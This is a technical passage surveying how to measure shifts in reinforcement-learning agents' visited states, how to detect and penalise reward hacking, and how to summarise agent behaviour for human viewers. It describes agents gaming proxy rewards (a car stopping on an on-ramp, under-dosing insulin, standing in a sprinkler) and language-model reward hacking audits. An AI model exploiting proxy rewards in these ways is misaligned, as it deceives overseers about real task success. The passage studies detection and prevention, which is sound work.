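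The method takes little enough computation that Kanervisto and colleagues could compare about 30,000 policies from four training algorithms. They plotted each policy as a point on t-SNE maps. Policies from two evolutionary algorithms, which change policies at random and keep the better ones, were spread widely across the maps. In the harder tasks, successive versions of a PPO agent formed thin trails, as one would expect from an algorithm designed to limit each update. Behaviour tended to change most early in training, while returns were still low.

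In another test, they used the distances during training to stop an update once the agent had changed too much. The test world had many doorway-like choices, in which two of the five actions sent the agent back to the start and two did nothing. Limits based on visited states worked better than no limit, but a limit based on actions worked best. The case against comparing actions is therefore stronger for describing agents than for training them. Kanervisto and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not yet practical during training, because it needs new runs after every update. It also needs more runs in very random environments, and it can only compare agents that act in the same environment.

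### Counting how far visits have moved

Total variation and KL divergence ignore how far apart two states are. If three agents stay in squares 1, 2 and 9 of a corridor respectively, the total variation distance between any two of them is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, even though squares 1 and 2 are neighbours.

*Optimal transport* takes account of this. It treats each distribution as a pile of sand and finds the way to reshape one pile into the other that moves the grains the shortest distance on average. That average is the *Wasserstein distance* W. It is 1 for squares 1 and 2, and 8 for squares 1 and 9. In the shortcut example, 30% of the visits have to move, so W is 0.6 if the shortcut is two units from the safe route and 6 if it is twenty units away.

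In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) survey how training algorithms use this idea. They explain that other ways of comparing distributions tend to fail when the two barely overlap, which is common when an untrained agent tries to copy an expert. They also stress that someone has to choose how to measure the distance between states. In a building, for example, two points on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but may be far apart on foot. The choice of units matters too, since recording a position in centimetres instead of metres gives it a hundred times more weight relative to the other features.

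The Wasserstein distance, W, also limits how much two policies' expected returns can differ. If the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states and actions, the returns differ by at most L × W / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With L at 1 and γ at 0.9, a distance of 0.05 limits the difference to 0.5. If the reward jumps sharply, as it does at a coin, L is large and the limit is loose. Two policies separated by a large distance can still have equal returns.

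### A training run as a path

Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, use this distance to follow a whole training run. Each update produces a new policy with its own state-action distribution v. The run is then a path from the first distribution, v₀, to the last, v_N, and its length is the sum of the distances between consecutive distributions.

Their *Effort of Sequential Learning* (ESL) divides the length of the path by the direct distance from start to finish:

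ESL = Σₖ W(vₖ, vₖ₊₁) / W(v₀, v_N)

A value of 1 means that training went straight to the final policy, and larger values mean more wandering. Their *Optimal Movement Ratio* (OMR) is the share of the path made up of steps that brought the agent closer to the optimal policy's distribution v\*:

OMR = Σ W(vₖ, vₖ₊₁) over steps that reduce W(vₖ, v\*) / Σₖ W(vₖ, vₖ₊₁)

For example, if we ignore actions, an agent's share of time on the shortcut might go from 0.10 to 0.40, back to 0.20, and then to the optimal 0.50. If the two routes are one unit apart, the steps measure 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. The path is 0.8 long and the direct distance is 0.4, so the ESL is 0.8/0.4, or 2. The first and last steps bring the agent closer to the optimum, so the OMR is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A step counts in full for the OMR even if it reduces the distance only slightly.

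Nkhumise and colleagues ran several algorithms 40 times each on a 5-by-5 grid where the reward depends on the distance to the goal. Moves always worked in one setting, while in another the agent went sideways 20% of the time. The algorithms included SAC and DQN, which train neural networks, and UCRL2 and PSRL, which are designed to explore small environments systematically.

| Algorithm | ESL, reliable moves | OMR, reliable moves | Updates, reliable moves | ESL, random moves | Successful runs, random moves |
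|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 9.26 | 0.58 | 1,480 | 445 | 92% |
| DQN | 12.4 | 0.54 | 226 | 458 | 24% |
| PSRL | 23.2 | 0.52 | 34 | 55.4 | 92% |
| UCRL2 | 47.2 | 0.49 | 61 | 198 | 32% |

When moves were reliable, SAC made far more updates than PSRL but took a more direct path, which a count of updates would not have revealed. Effort also rose with difficulty. Q-learning's ESL was lowest on the 5-by-5 grid with frequent rewards and highest on a 15-by-15 grid with a reward only at the goal.

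In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the OMR of SAC and another algorithm, DDPG, stayed near 0.5 for most of training, then rose sharply just before they reached an optimal policy. Nkhumise and colleagues conclude that most updates were pure exploration and only the last ones moved toward the solution.

### How much of the path is noise?

The ranking reverses on the random grid, where SAC goes from the most direct path to nearly the least direct. Part of this is probably because Nkhumise and colleagues estimated each policy's distribution from a few runs, and sampling error makes similar policies look further apart. SAC's ESL fell from 849 with one run per policy to 619 with three, 445 with six and 428 with nine. This error adds to the length of every update along the path but only once to the direct distance, so it inflates the ESL more when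 there are more updates. SAC and DQN update after every move, whereas UCRL2 and PSRL update once per episode.

The number of saved versions, or *checkpoints*, affects the result even without noise. In the shortcut example, an analyst who didn't save the version with a share of 0.40 would see a path from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.50. The ESL and OMR would both be 1, so the analyst would miss the detour. Comparing algorithms fairly would require saving versions at comparable intervals and using enough runs for the result to settle, and there is no general rule for either.

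Both indices also assume that the final policy is optimal, which Nkhumise and colleagues call a key limitation. They prove that stopping at a worse policy can't lower the ESL by more than a fraction 2W(v_N, v\*) / W(v₀, v_N). If the final policy is one unit from the optimal one and five units from the start, the ESL can be at most 40% too low. But an analyst who doesn't know the optimal policy can't calculate this bound, and the proof doesn't limit how far the ESL might be overestimated. In their experiments, runs that ended at a worse policy always had a higher average ESL than runs that succeeded. For SAC on the random grid, the average was 853 for the runs that ended at a worse policy and 445 for those that succeeded.

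They argue that unsuccessful runs still rank the algorithms in the same order as successful ones. This is true with six runs per policy, but with one run per policy, SAC and DQN swap places. SAC's average ESL is 849 in successful training runs and 3,623 in unsuccessful ones, while DQN's is 564 and 3,911. SAC's figure of 3,623 has a standard deviation of 4,166, so the order of those two means little. PSRL came first and UCRL2 second in every case, which is better evidence for the claim.

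### Putting the order back

Visitation distributions record which states an agent visited, but not the order in which it visited them. This is why Zhu and colleagues call a similar summary of a single run a "bag of states". A robot that inspects a shelf and then lifts a box can spend the same time in each state as one that lifts the box first.

*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) compares runs step by step, which preserves the order of the states. It starts two policies in the same state, records the largest gap between their states at any step, and averages this over many pairs of runs. One experiment uses this distance to compare two policies for a simulated underwater vehicle. An agent that follows the same route as another but a few steps late can seem far away from it by this measure. The randomness in the two runs is also independent, so even two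 copies of the same policy are some distance apart in a random environment.

Another approach treats a run as a string of symbols and compares strings by the edits that turn one into the other. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) uses this to detect changes in the environment rather than in the agent. If the policy and environment are both deterministic and the policy has not changed, an agent that starts visiting new states is probably in an environment that now works differently. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of shift, including shifts in the starting position, in what the agent observes and in how the environment responds. To compare policies, an analyst has to hold all of these fixed.

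### When is a shift large enough to notice?

Every method produces a number, and someone has to decide how large it must be to deserve attention. The drift detector in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* flags any feature whose KL divergence is above 0.10 by default. Suppose each of the three states in the shortcut example falls in its own bin, and the agent's share of time on the shortcut rises from 10% to 25% at the expense of the safe route. The divergence, in the direction the program uses, would be only 0.08, so the program would not flag the change even though the agent would be taking the risky shortcut two and a half times as often.

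An analyst can't infer the right threshold for one distance from the threshold for another. When Kanervisto and colleagues searched for the best limit on how much an agent could change per update, they settled on 0.4 for action probabilities, 10 for the single Gaussian and 0.05 for supervectors. They tried eight or nine settings of each and kept the one that led to the best learning. An analyst who only wants to describe an agent can't choose a threshold this way.

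A more defensible starting point is to measure the distance between two batches of runs from the same version of an agent. If that distance is typically 0.05, a distance of 0.06 between two versions is weak evidence of any change. The distance within one version is a lower limit for what counts as a real difference, though a real difference may still be unimportant.

Researchers can also vary their heuristic choices and check whether the conclusion still holds. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) does this for three ways of training simulated bodies, which it ranks by a measure that depends on a 5% margin. The ranking stayed the same in every training run at margins of 1%, 2.5% and 10%. It also stayed the same on all six sets of visited states tested, although the choice of set changed one policy's score by up to 6.4 percentage points. A smaller difference between two of the methods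 reversed in one training run at the narrower margins, so the study gives it less weight.

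## What can a shift in visited states show, and what does it miss?

If the distance between two versions of an agent is well above the noise, the two versions almost certainly spend their time differently. Developers also want to know whether the change is harmful and what the agent has learned. Visited states should help most with detecting reward hacking, because an agent that exploits a flaw in its reward often has to visit states that a well-behaved agent seldom visits.

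*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a definition of reward hacking on this idea. Developers can rarely write down the *true reward*, which captures everything they want, so they train agents on a *proxy*. In a traffic simulation, the true reward depends on commute times and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But an agent trained on the proxy learns to stop its car permanently on the on-ramp, so that cars on the highway never have to slow down for merging traffic. This raises the average speed, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

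Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so normal driving would not have revealed the proxy's failure. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, such as one that imitates human drivers. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

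### Small changes in actions can add up

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent's action probabilities differ from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the penalty should depend on visited states instead. In one of their examples, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. An agent trained on the proxy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, so that its actions look similar but the patient's glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

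A small change in action probabilities can greatly change how often an agent visits a state, as a simplified version of the task in their proof shows. An agent starts in a good state and at each step has a 1% chance of choosing an action that moves it permanently to a bad state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state's share of the visitation distribution is 49.7%. Doubling the chance to 2% changes the action probabilities by only 0.01 but raises the bad state's share to 66.4%. With a discount factor of 0.999, doubling the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the share by about as much, from 50.0% to 66.6%, although the action probabilities change by only 0.001.

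The change in actions can therefore be arbitrarily small while the damage stays about the same. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that no standard penalty on actions can guarantee an improvement in true return. For any such penalty, there is a task where some policy beats the base policy on the penalised proxy but does worse on the true reward. The proof doesn't show how common such tasks are.

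Penalising the shift in visited states and actions does give a guarantee. It uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the base policy's distribution p and the new policy's distribution q:

χ²(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s, a)² / p(s, a) − 1

If we ignore actions and return to the agent with the shortcut, p is (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) and q is (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), so χ² is 0.15 + 1.60 + 0.30 − 1, or 1.05. The guarantee is

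gain in true return ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy return − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. Returns here are average rewards per step, and each gain is in standard deviations of the reward in question under the base policy. If the proxy pays 1 on the shortcut and 0 elsewhere, its average rises from 0.10 to 0.40, which is a gain of one standard deviation. With r at 0.8, the true return must then rise by at least 0.48 standard deviations. With r at 0.2, the lower limit is just below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

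Developers can't calculate the correlation r without knowing the true reward for at least a sample of visits. The guarantee also fails if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in states that the base policy never visits, so the reward there could be arbitrarily bad. They train agents against the worst reward function that fits the assumed correlation, and report better worst-case returns than the χ² penalty gives.

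### Five tests of the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Besides traffic and glucose, they used a pandemic simulation whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained on human preferences. In the grid world, the robot also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The language model's proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one stood in for the true reward.

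The table gives the median true return over five training runs for the χ² version of each penalty. Higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 |
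| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up worse than its base policy. Penalising states and actions together worked better than penalising actions alone in all four control tasks. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, agents trained with the penalty on actions alone did no better than the base policy. For the language model the two penalties are equivalent, because each run was a single prompt and response, with no later state for the response to affect. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to have different effects when language models train on longer conversations or with tools.

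The case for looking at states alone is weaker. In the traffic environment, a penalty on states alone barely improved on the base policy and did worse than the penalty on actions. A version of the state penalty based on KL divergence matched the penalty on actions in the median run, but its results varied enormously between runs.

Each figure in the table also comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing that strength required the true reward. A developer without the true reward would probably do worse. Even with this advantage, the best pandemic result in the table is −10.68, far from the −2.65 of an agent trained on the true reward. In the glucose task, the penalty on states and actions came much closer, scoring −47.6 compared with −43.4 for an agent trained on the true reward.

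Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried the penalties with weaker base policies, such as a glucose policy trained on only a few expert demonstrations. A strong penalty keeps the agent close to a poor policy, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy again. Their own method collects preferences between pairs of runs, one from the agent and one from the base policy, and uses them to correct the proxy. It outperformed the penalty, even though they had used the true reward to choose the penalty's settings. But the preferences came from a simulation based on the true reward, not from people.

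### Detecting a hack in a finished policy

A penalty acts during training, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, asked whether reward hacking can be detected in a finished policy without seeing the true reward. They had found that larger networks sometimes switched abruptly to exploiting the proxy reward. In a traffic task, smaller networks let the car merge, while larger ones stopped it.

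The Polynomaly benchmark provides a trusted policy with acceptable but not outstanding results, and a set of unknown policies with networks of different sizes. A detector must identify which of the unknown policies are problematic. One of the researchers labelled these policies by their true returns and left out the ambiguous cases, which probably makes the task easier than in practice.

The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would have in the same state. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance:

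H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

For example, suppose that at one step of a 200-step run, the trusted policy would keep the current lockdown level with probability 0.9 and raise it with probability 0.1, while the unknown policy would keep it with probability 0.1 and raise it with probability 0.9. The distance at that step is 0.4. If the policies agree at the other 199 steps, the mean distance is 0.002, but the range from lowest to highest is 0.4. The mean is therefore better for detecting small, persistent differences, and the range is better for detecting brief, large ones.

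The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon is another distance, based on KL divergence.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
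| On-ramp, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| On-ramp, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector worked well on every task, as each scored below 60% on at least one. A developer facing a new task would therefore not know whether to use the mean or the range. The tests also used few policies. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, there are only 21 pairs to compare, so a score of 81.0% means that the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly.

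These detectors compare the two policies' actions in the states that the unknown policy visits, but not how often each policy visits each state. Comparing visits might work better in the on-ramp task where the reward uses speed instead of commute time, because a car that never leaves the ramp visits very different states from one that merges. Pan and colleagues report no such detector.

Later researchers, such as Laidlaw and colleagues, have used these environments mainly to study prevention, and no later detector seems to have been tested on Polynomaly itself. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) proposes several detectors for reinforcement learning. One compares the proxy reward with performance on the true objective, which Polynomaly withholds. Another flags an episode when its anomaly score exceeds the 90th percentile of training scores, so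 it would flag about one in ten episodes even if nothing had changed. For language models, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes simple visitation frequencies as insufficient and recommends looking at meaning and internal activations.

### Successful learning also shifts states

The size of a shift in visited states doesn't show whether an agent has got better or worse. An untrained agent wanders around the T-shaped maze, whereas a trained one goes to the pill, so learning the task greatly changes which states the agent visits. Even a perfect detector of shifts would flag this improvement.

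The direction of a shift in visited states doesn't show whether an agent is misaligned, because that depends on the true reward. In the glucose simulation of Pan and colleagues, the proxy reward measured health risk and the true reward measured the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but counted as misaligned because it cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues used roughly the opposite rewards, so giving too little insulin was the hack. The same shift in glucose levels could therefore count as a failure in one study and an improvement in the other.

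*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives an example in which visits to the same square can be harmful or harmless. An agent should move a box upwards, but a square at the bottom gives an unintended bonus of 5. In one version, an agent that keeps collecting the bonus pushes the box down. In another, collecting the bonus doesn't interfere with moving the box up. More visits to that square are therefore a sign of trouble only in the first version.

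*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a similar point about language models trained on scores from an automatic checker. Suppose the checker gives the same scores in two cases, but every rewarded answer is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training can then produce exactly the same prompts, answers, rewards and updates in both cases. A fixed rule that uses only this record to judge whether the rewarded answers are all correct must give the same result both times, so it is wrong in one case. A distance between visitation distributions computed from the record is also the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as an independent check of some of the answers.

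This also limits what a penalty on visited states can do. Suppose a genuine improvement raises the proxy return by 5 and shifts the agent's visits by 2 units, while a hack raises the return by 8 and shifts them by 1.5. The hack scores higher however strong the penalty is, because it has both the higher return and the smaller shift. Some hacks need only a small change in the states visited. In one of Opryshko and colleagues' tasks, for example, a robot arm gets a bonus of 50 for staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames.

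Their alternative filters the agent's experiences instead of penalising distance. For each new experience, a program predicts how the agent would behave after training with it and without it. The program then scores both predicted policies using the agent's current estimate of the return, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the three simulated robot tasks, agents that stopped learning after their initial training did much worse.

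However, the method needs initial data without any hacking. For the four grid worlds, the researchers removed the opportunity to hack and collected the data in these modified environments. A developer who doesn't know about a hack couldn't remove the opportunity for it.

### Different behaviour, identical visits

Two agents can behave differently even when the distance between them is zero. The two versions of the agent with the shortcut have a total variation distance of 0.30 when the analyst counts the safe route and the shortcut separately. If both routes fall in the same bin, each version spends 70% of its time in that bin and 30% at the goal, so the distance is 0. Smaller bins would separate the routes, but the counts would be noisier.

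Agents that behave differently can also have matching visits when the bins are perfect. Suppose one robot patrols three rooms in the order A, B, C and another in the order A, C, B. In the long run, each spends a third of its time in each room, so the distance between their state frequencies is 0. If both start in A and visits are discounted by a factor of 0.9, the distance is about 0.03, because the robots first reach B and C at different times.

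Counting actions along with states separates these two robots completely. In room A, the first always heads for B and the second for C. They also choose differently in the other rooms, so the distance between their state-action frequencies is 1. This method requires recording the actions, and it needs more data because there are more combinations to count.

State-action frequencies can even recover the policy itself, provided that the policy is memoryless, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. In that case π(a | s) is the same at every step, so d(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s). Dividing both sides by d(s) gives

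π(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s)

If a fork accounts for 0.20 of an agent's distribution and turning left there accounts for 0.15, the agent turns left at the fork with probability 0.75. In a state the agent never visits, both numbers are 0, so the ratio is undefined and the frequencies don't show what the agent would do there. If a state appears only four times in the records, the estimate is based on four decisions.

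Someone could know an agent's policy in every state it visited and still not know its goal. The CoinRun agent's behaviour in its training levels fitted both "get the coin" and "go right", so even a perfect record of its choices in those levels would not have shown which goal it had.

Two agents can also behave differently but have the same long-run state-action frequencies if one of them has a memory. Suppose one guard robot alternates between left and right each time it returns to a junction, while another chooses at random with equal probability. Both go left half the time, so their frequencies are the same. But the random robot will sometimes neglect one side for a long time. It has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the same side on five consecutive visits, which the alternating robot never does.

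Features of the sequence can tell the two robots apart. The alternating robot never turns left twice in a row, while the other does so in a quarter of successive pairs of visits. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length, so it's hard to count them all, and researchers often train a network to summarise each run instead. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) did this with runs from a collection called Terminal-Wrench. A simple classifier that used the summaries caught 83.0% of the hacking runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. A language model acting as a judge caught 71.3% at the same false-alarm rate, and cost about 10,000 times as much per run. The classifier had to learn from runs already labelled as hacking or not, so it may not recognise a new kind of hack.

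Even the full sequence may leave out the relevant evidence. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a language model could identify reward hacking from the task description, the run and its outcome. On 40 runs, the model was right only 36.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It missed most real hacks and flagged most legitimate runs. People who label such runs may also need to know how the scoring program works and whether an attempt to exploit it affected the reward. These results suggest that adding the order of events won't always be enough. They don't contradict the result of Belenky and colleagues, since the runs were different and this model had no special training.

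### One disaster in 10,000 steps

Some dangerous changes are so rare that they barely affect the distance between the distributions of visited states. If an agent begins to enter a disastrous state once in every 10,000 steps, the share of steps it spends there rises from 0 to 0.0001 and the share it spends elsewhere falls by the same amount, so the total variation distance is 0.0001.

Sampling noise is far larger than this. Suppose an analyst draws 10,000 independent samples from an agent that visits 100 bins equally often. Each bin should get 100 visits, but chance will put its count off by about 8 on average. Over 100 bins, that adds up to about 800 visits, or 0.08 of the total. The distance is half of that, 0.04, which is about 400 times as large as the signal. Comparing two such samples with each other raises the noise to about 0.056.

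The noise falls only with the square root of the number of samples. To reduce it to 0.0001, the analyst would need about 1.6 billion samples, and probably many more steps than that, since successive steps in a run are not independent. Counting actions as well as states would increase the noise. With four actions, the 100 bins become 400 combinations, and if these are equally likely, the noise doubles to 0.08.

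The χ² divergence is more sensitive to rare states than the KL divergence, but both can depend on the tiny share that a program assigns to unvisited states. If the disastrous state has a share of 10⁻⁸ under the old policy, it alone adds 1 to the χ² divergence, nearly as much as the whole shift to the shortcut. With a share of 10⁻⁶, it adds only 0.01. Extreme values can also make training unstable. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the penalty on each step in their control tasks and ignore the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate the overall divergence. A state that the agent enters in 0.01% of steps could easily be among the values they ignore.

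An alarm for that state works much better. Over about 30,000 independent steps, a program that reports every entry into the state has a 95% chance of catching at least one. It doesn't need to estimate how often the agent visits the other states. But someone has to know in advance that the state is disastrous, and the program has to be able to recognise it. Finding no entries would only put an upper limit on how often they occur.

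Rare behaviour is also a problem for detectors that look at whole runs. An audit described in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open language model, confirmed reward hacking in only 4 of 4,352 runs, all on the same task. A detector as accurate on these runs as the one Belenky and colleagues report would catch about three of the four hacks, but it would also flag about 217 legitimate runs. Someone would have to check more than 70 flagged runs for every hack found.

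Researchers can make the test easier by planting opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known exploits into text games so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent uses them. This avoids the noise and the need for a human judge. But an agent that ignores the planted exploits may still use an unknown one, which the check would not detect.

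## Do selected scenes help people predict an agent?

Distances between visited states can show that an agent has changed, but someone usually still has to watch it to see what it now does. Most of its behaviour is routine. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, and a viewer who stops watching after ten minutes may miss the one junction where it drives badly. Several research groups have therefore written programs that pick a few short scenes from an agent's runs and show people only those.

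### The HIGHLIGHTS rule

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pick scenes by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-value in a state, the rule that ranked the squares of the T-shaped maze:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

They call this gap the state's importance. For a car, choosing between two streets that reach the same place at the same time has an importance near zero, while the choice at a motorway exit has a higher importance because missing the exit causes a long delay.

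The program runs the agent 50 times and keeps the five most important scenes. Each scene is a clip of 40 states, ending ten states after the important one, so the viewer sees what led up to the choice and what followed. Once the program has five scenes, it replaces the least important one whenever a new state scores higher.

This can fill the summary with near-copies of one situation. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose the summary holds two scenes in which a ghost is close to Pac-Man, with importances of 90 and 85, and one in which Pac-Man eats a power pill, with an importance of 40. A third ghost scene, most similar to the second, has an importance of 88. The basic rule would drop the power-pill scene to make room for it, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV drops the ghost scene with an importance of 85.

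Amir and Amir tested both versions on three agents trained on a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips and clips from the start of the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 70%. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times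 as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS when people compared the two weaker agents, but did not differ significantly for the other two pairs.

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural-network agents and 133 people. One of their three Pac-Man agents earned the normal score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were significantly better at picking the higher-scoring agent than people who saw randomly sampled scenes. They were also better at naming the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either result, and most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers.

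Important scenes therefore help people rank agents, and probably describe their strategies. But a viewer can tell which of two agents plays better without knowing what either would do in a new situation.

### When a mistake hides the scene

The importance rule relies on the agent's own Q-values. Suppose an agent stands near a cliff and can turn back or walk on. Walking on is actually worth −20 because the agent would fall, but the agent hasn't learned this and gives turning back a Q-value of 5.0 and walking on 4.9. The state's importance is the difference, 0.1, so the program leaves the scene out of the summary. In another state, the agent can pick up a bonus or ignore it. Both choices are harmless, but the agent gives them Q-values of 8 and 2, so the state's importance is 6 and the program includes it.

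If the agent's Q-values accounted for the fall, the cliff would score 25 and come first, so the scene is left out because of the agent's mistake. The rule also ignores which action the agent takes. If the two Q-values were swapped, the agent would walk off the cliff and the state would still score 0.1. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents in particular may not recognise the states that people would consider important.

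The rule also works poorly when an agent has many possible actions. A car can nearly always swerve into oncoming traffic, so the gap between the best and worst action may be large at every point on an ordinary road. The rule also favours the last step before a reward. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested it on a Pac-Man food-eating task, and the states it marked as important were those with Pac-Man right next to the food, which show little about how Pac-Man got there.

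*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out a further difficulty for people comparing two agents. Both agents may consider the same states important and act alike in them, so their summaries can look similar even if one agent is much better overall. The paper proposes showing where the agents disagree instead.

A program could also pick the scenes that best let a viewer reconstruct the rest of the policy, as *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) does. This requires a model of how people generalise from what they see, and the program will choose scenes badly if that model is inaccurate.

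### Rare, frequent and uncertain situations

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use several rules for choosing scenes. They count how often the agent visits each state and pick the most frequent and the rarest. They also pick states where the agent is most and least certain what to do, measured by how evenly it spreads its choices over the N available actions:

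evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

If an agent has four actions, its evenness is 0 when it always chooses the same one, 0.5 when it splits its choices equally between two, and 1 when it uses all four equally.

Another rule picks out *minima* and *maxima*. A minimum is a state whose value is no higher than that of any state the agent has reached from it in one step, so the agent favours leaving it. A maximum is the reverse. A separate search finds a likely route from a minimum to a maximum, which is shown as a single clip.

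The evenness rule could select the cliff. Evenness is close to 1 where an agent chooses at random between two actions with nearly equal Q-values, but it is 0 for an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. For that agent, Sequeira and Gervasio suggest applying the formula to the Q-values themselves, scaled to add up to 1. The cliff would then score almost 1 and the bonus 0.72. But a choice between two equally good paths would also score 1, so the viewer might have to watch many harmless scenes to find the cliff.

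Sequeira and Gervasio tried the rules on the video game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on logs. They built three agents with known strengths and faults. The first was tuned to play well and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from further away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. It reached level 2.0 on average. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, instead of the usual 200. It never got past level 1, because it stayed out of the river and cars kept hitting it.

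The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with clips of all three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that people would believe they were watching humans play. Participants judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and how much help it needed.

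The table uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare people's view of the three agents' relative abilities with the agents' real results. A value of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is the largest possible mismatch.

| Scenes shown | Could reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
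| Minima and maxima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain choices | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain choices | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| One scene of each type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One route from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw only frequent scenes judged accurately which agents could reach high levels but judged poorly which needed help. The reverse was true for people who saw only rare scenes. People who saw both frequent and rare scenes did well on both questions. Showing one scene of each type worked badly, perhaps because the mixture was confusing. Half of those scenes also showed rare or difficult moments, which made the agents look worse than they were.

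Scenes with high-certainty choices seem to do as well as any mixture in the table, but they misled people about the cautious agent. The divergence for where that agent spent its time was 0.70 with high-certainty choices and 0.04 with low-certainty ones. Sequeira and Gervasio's results support their conclusion that no single kind of summary gives a correct picture of every agent.

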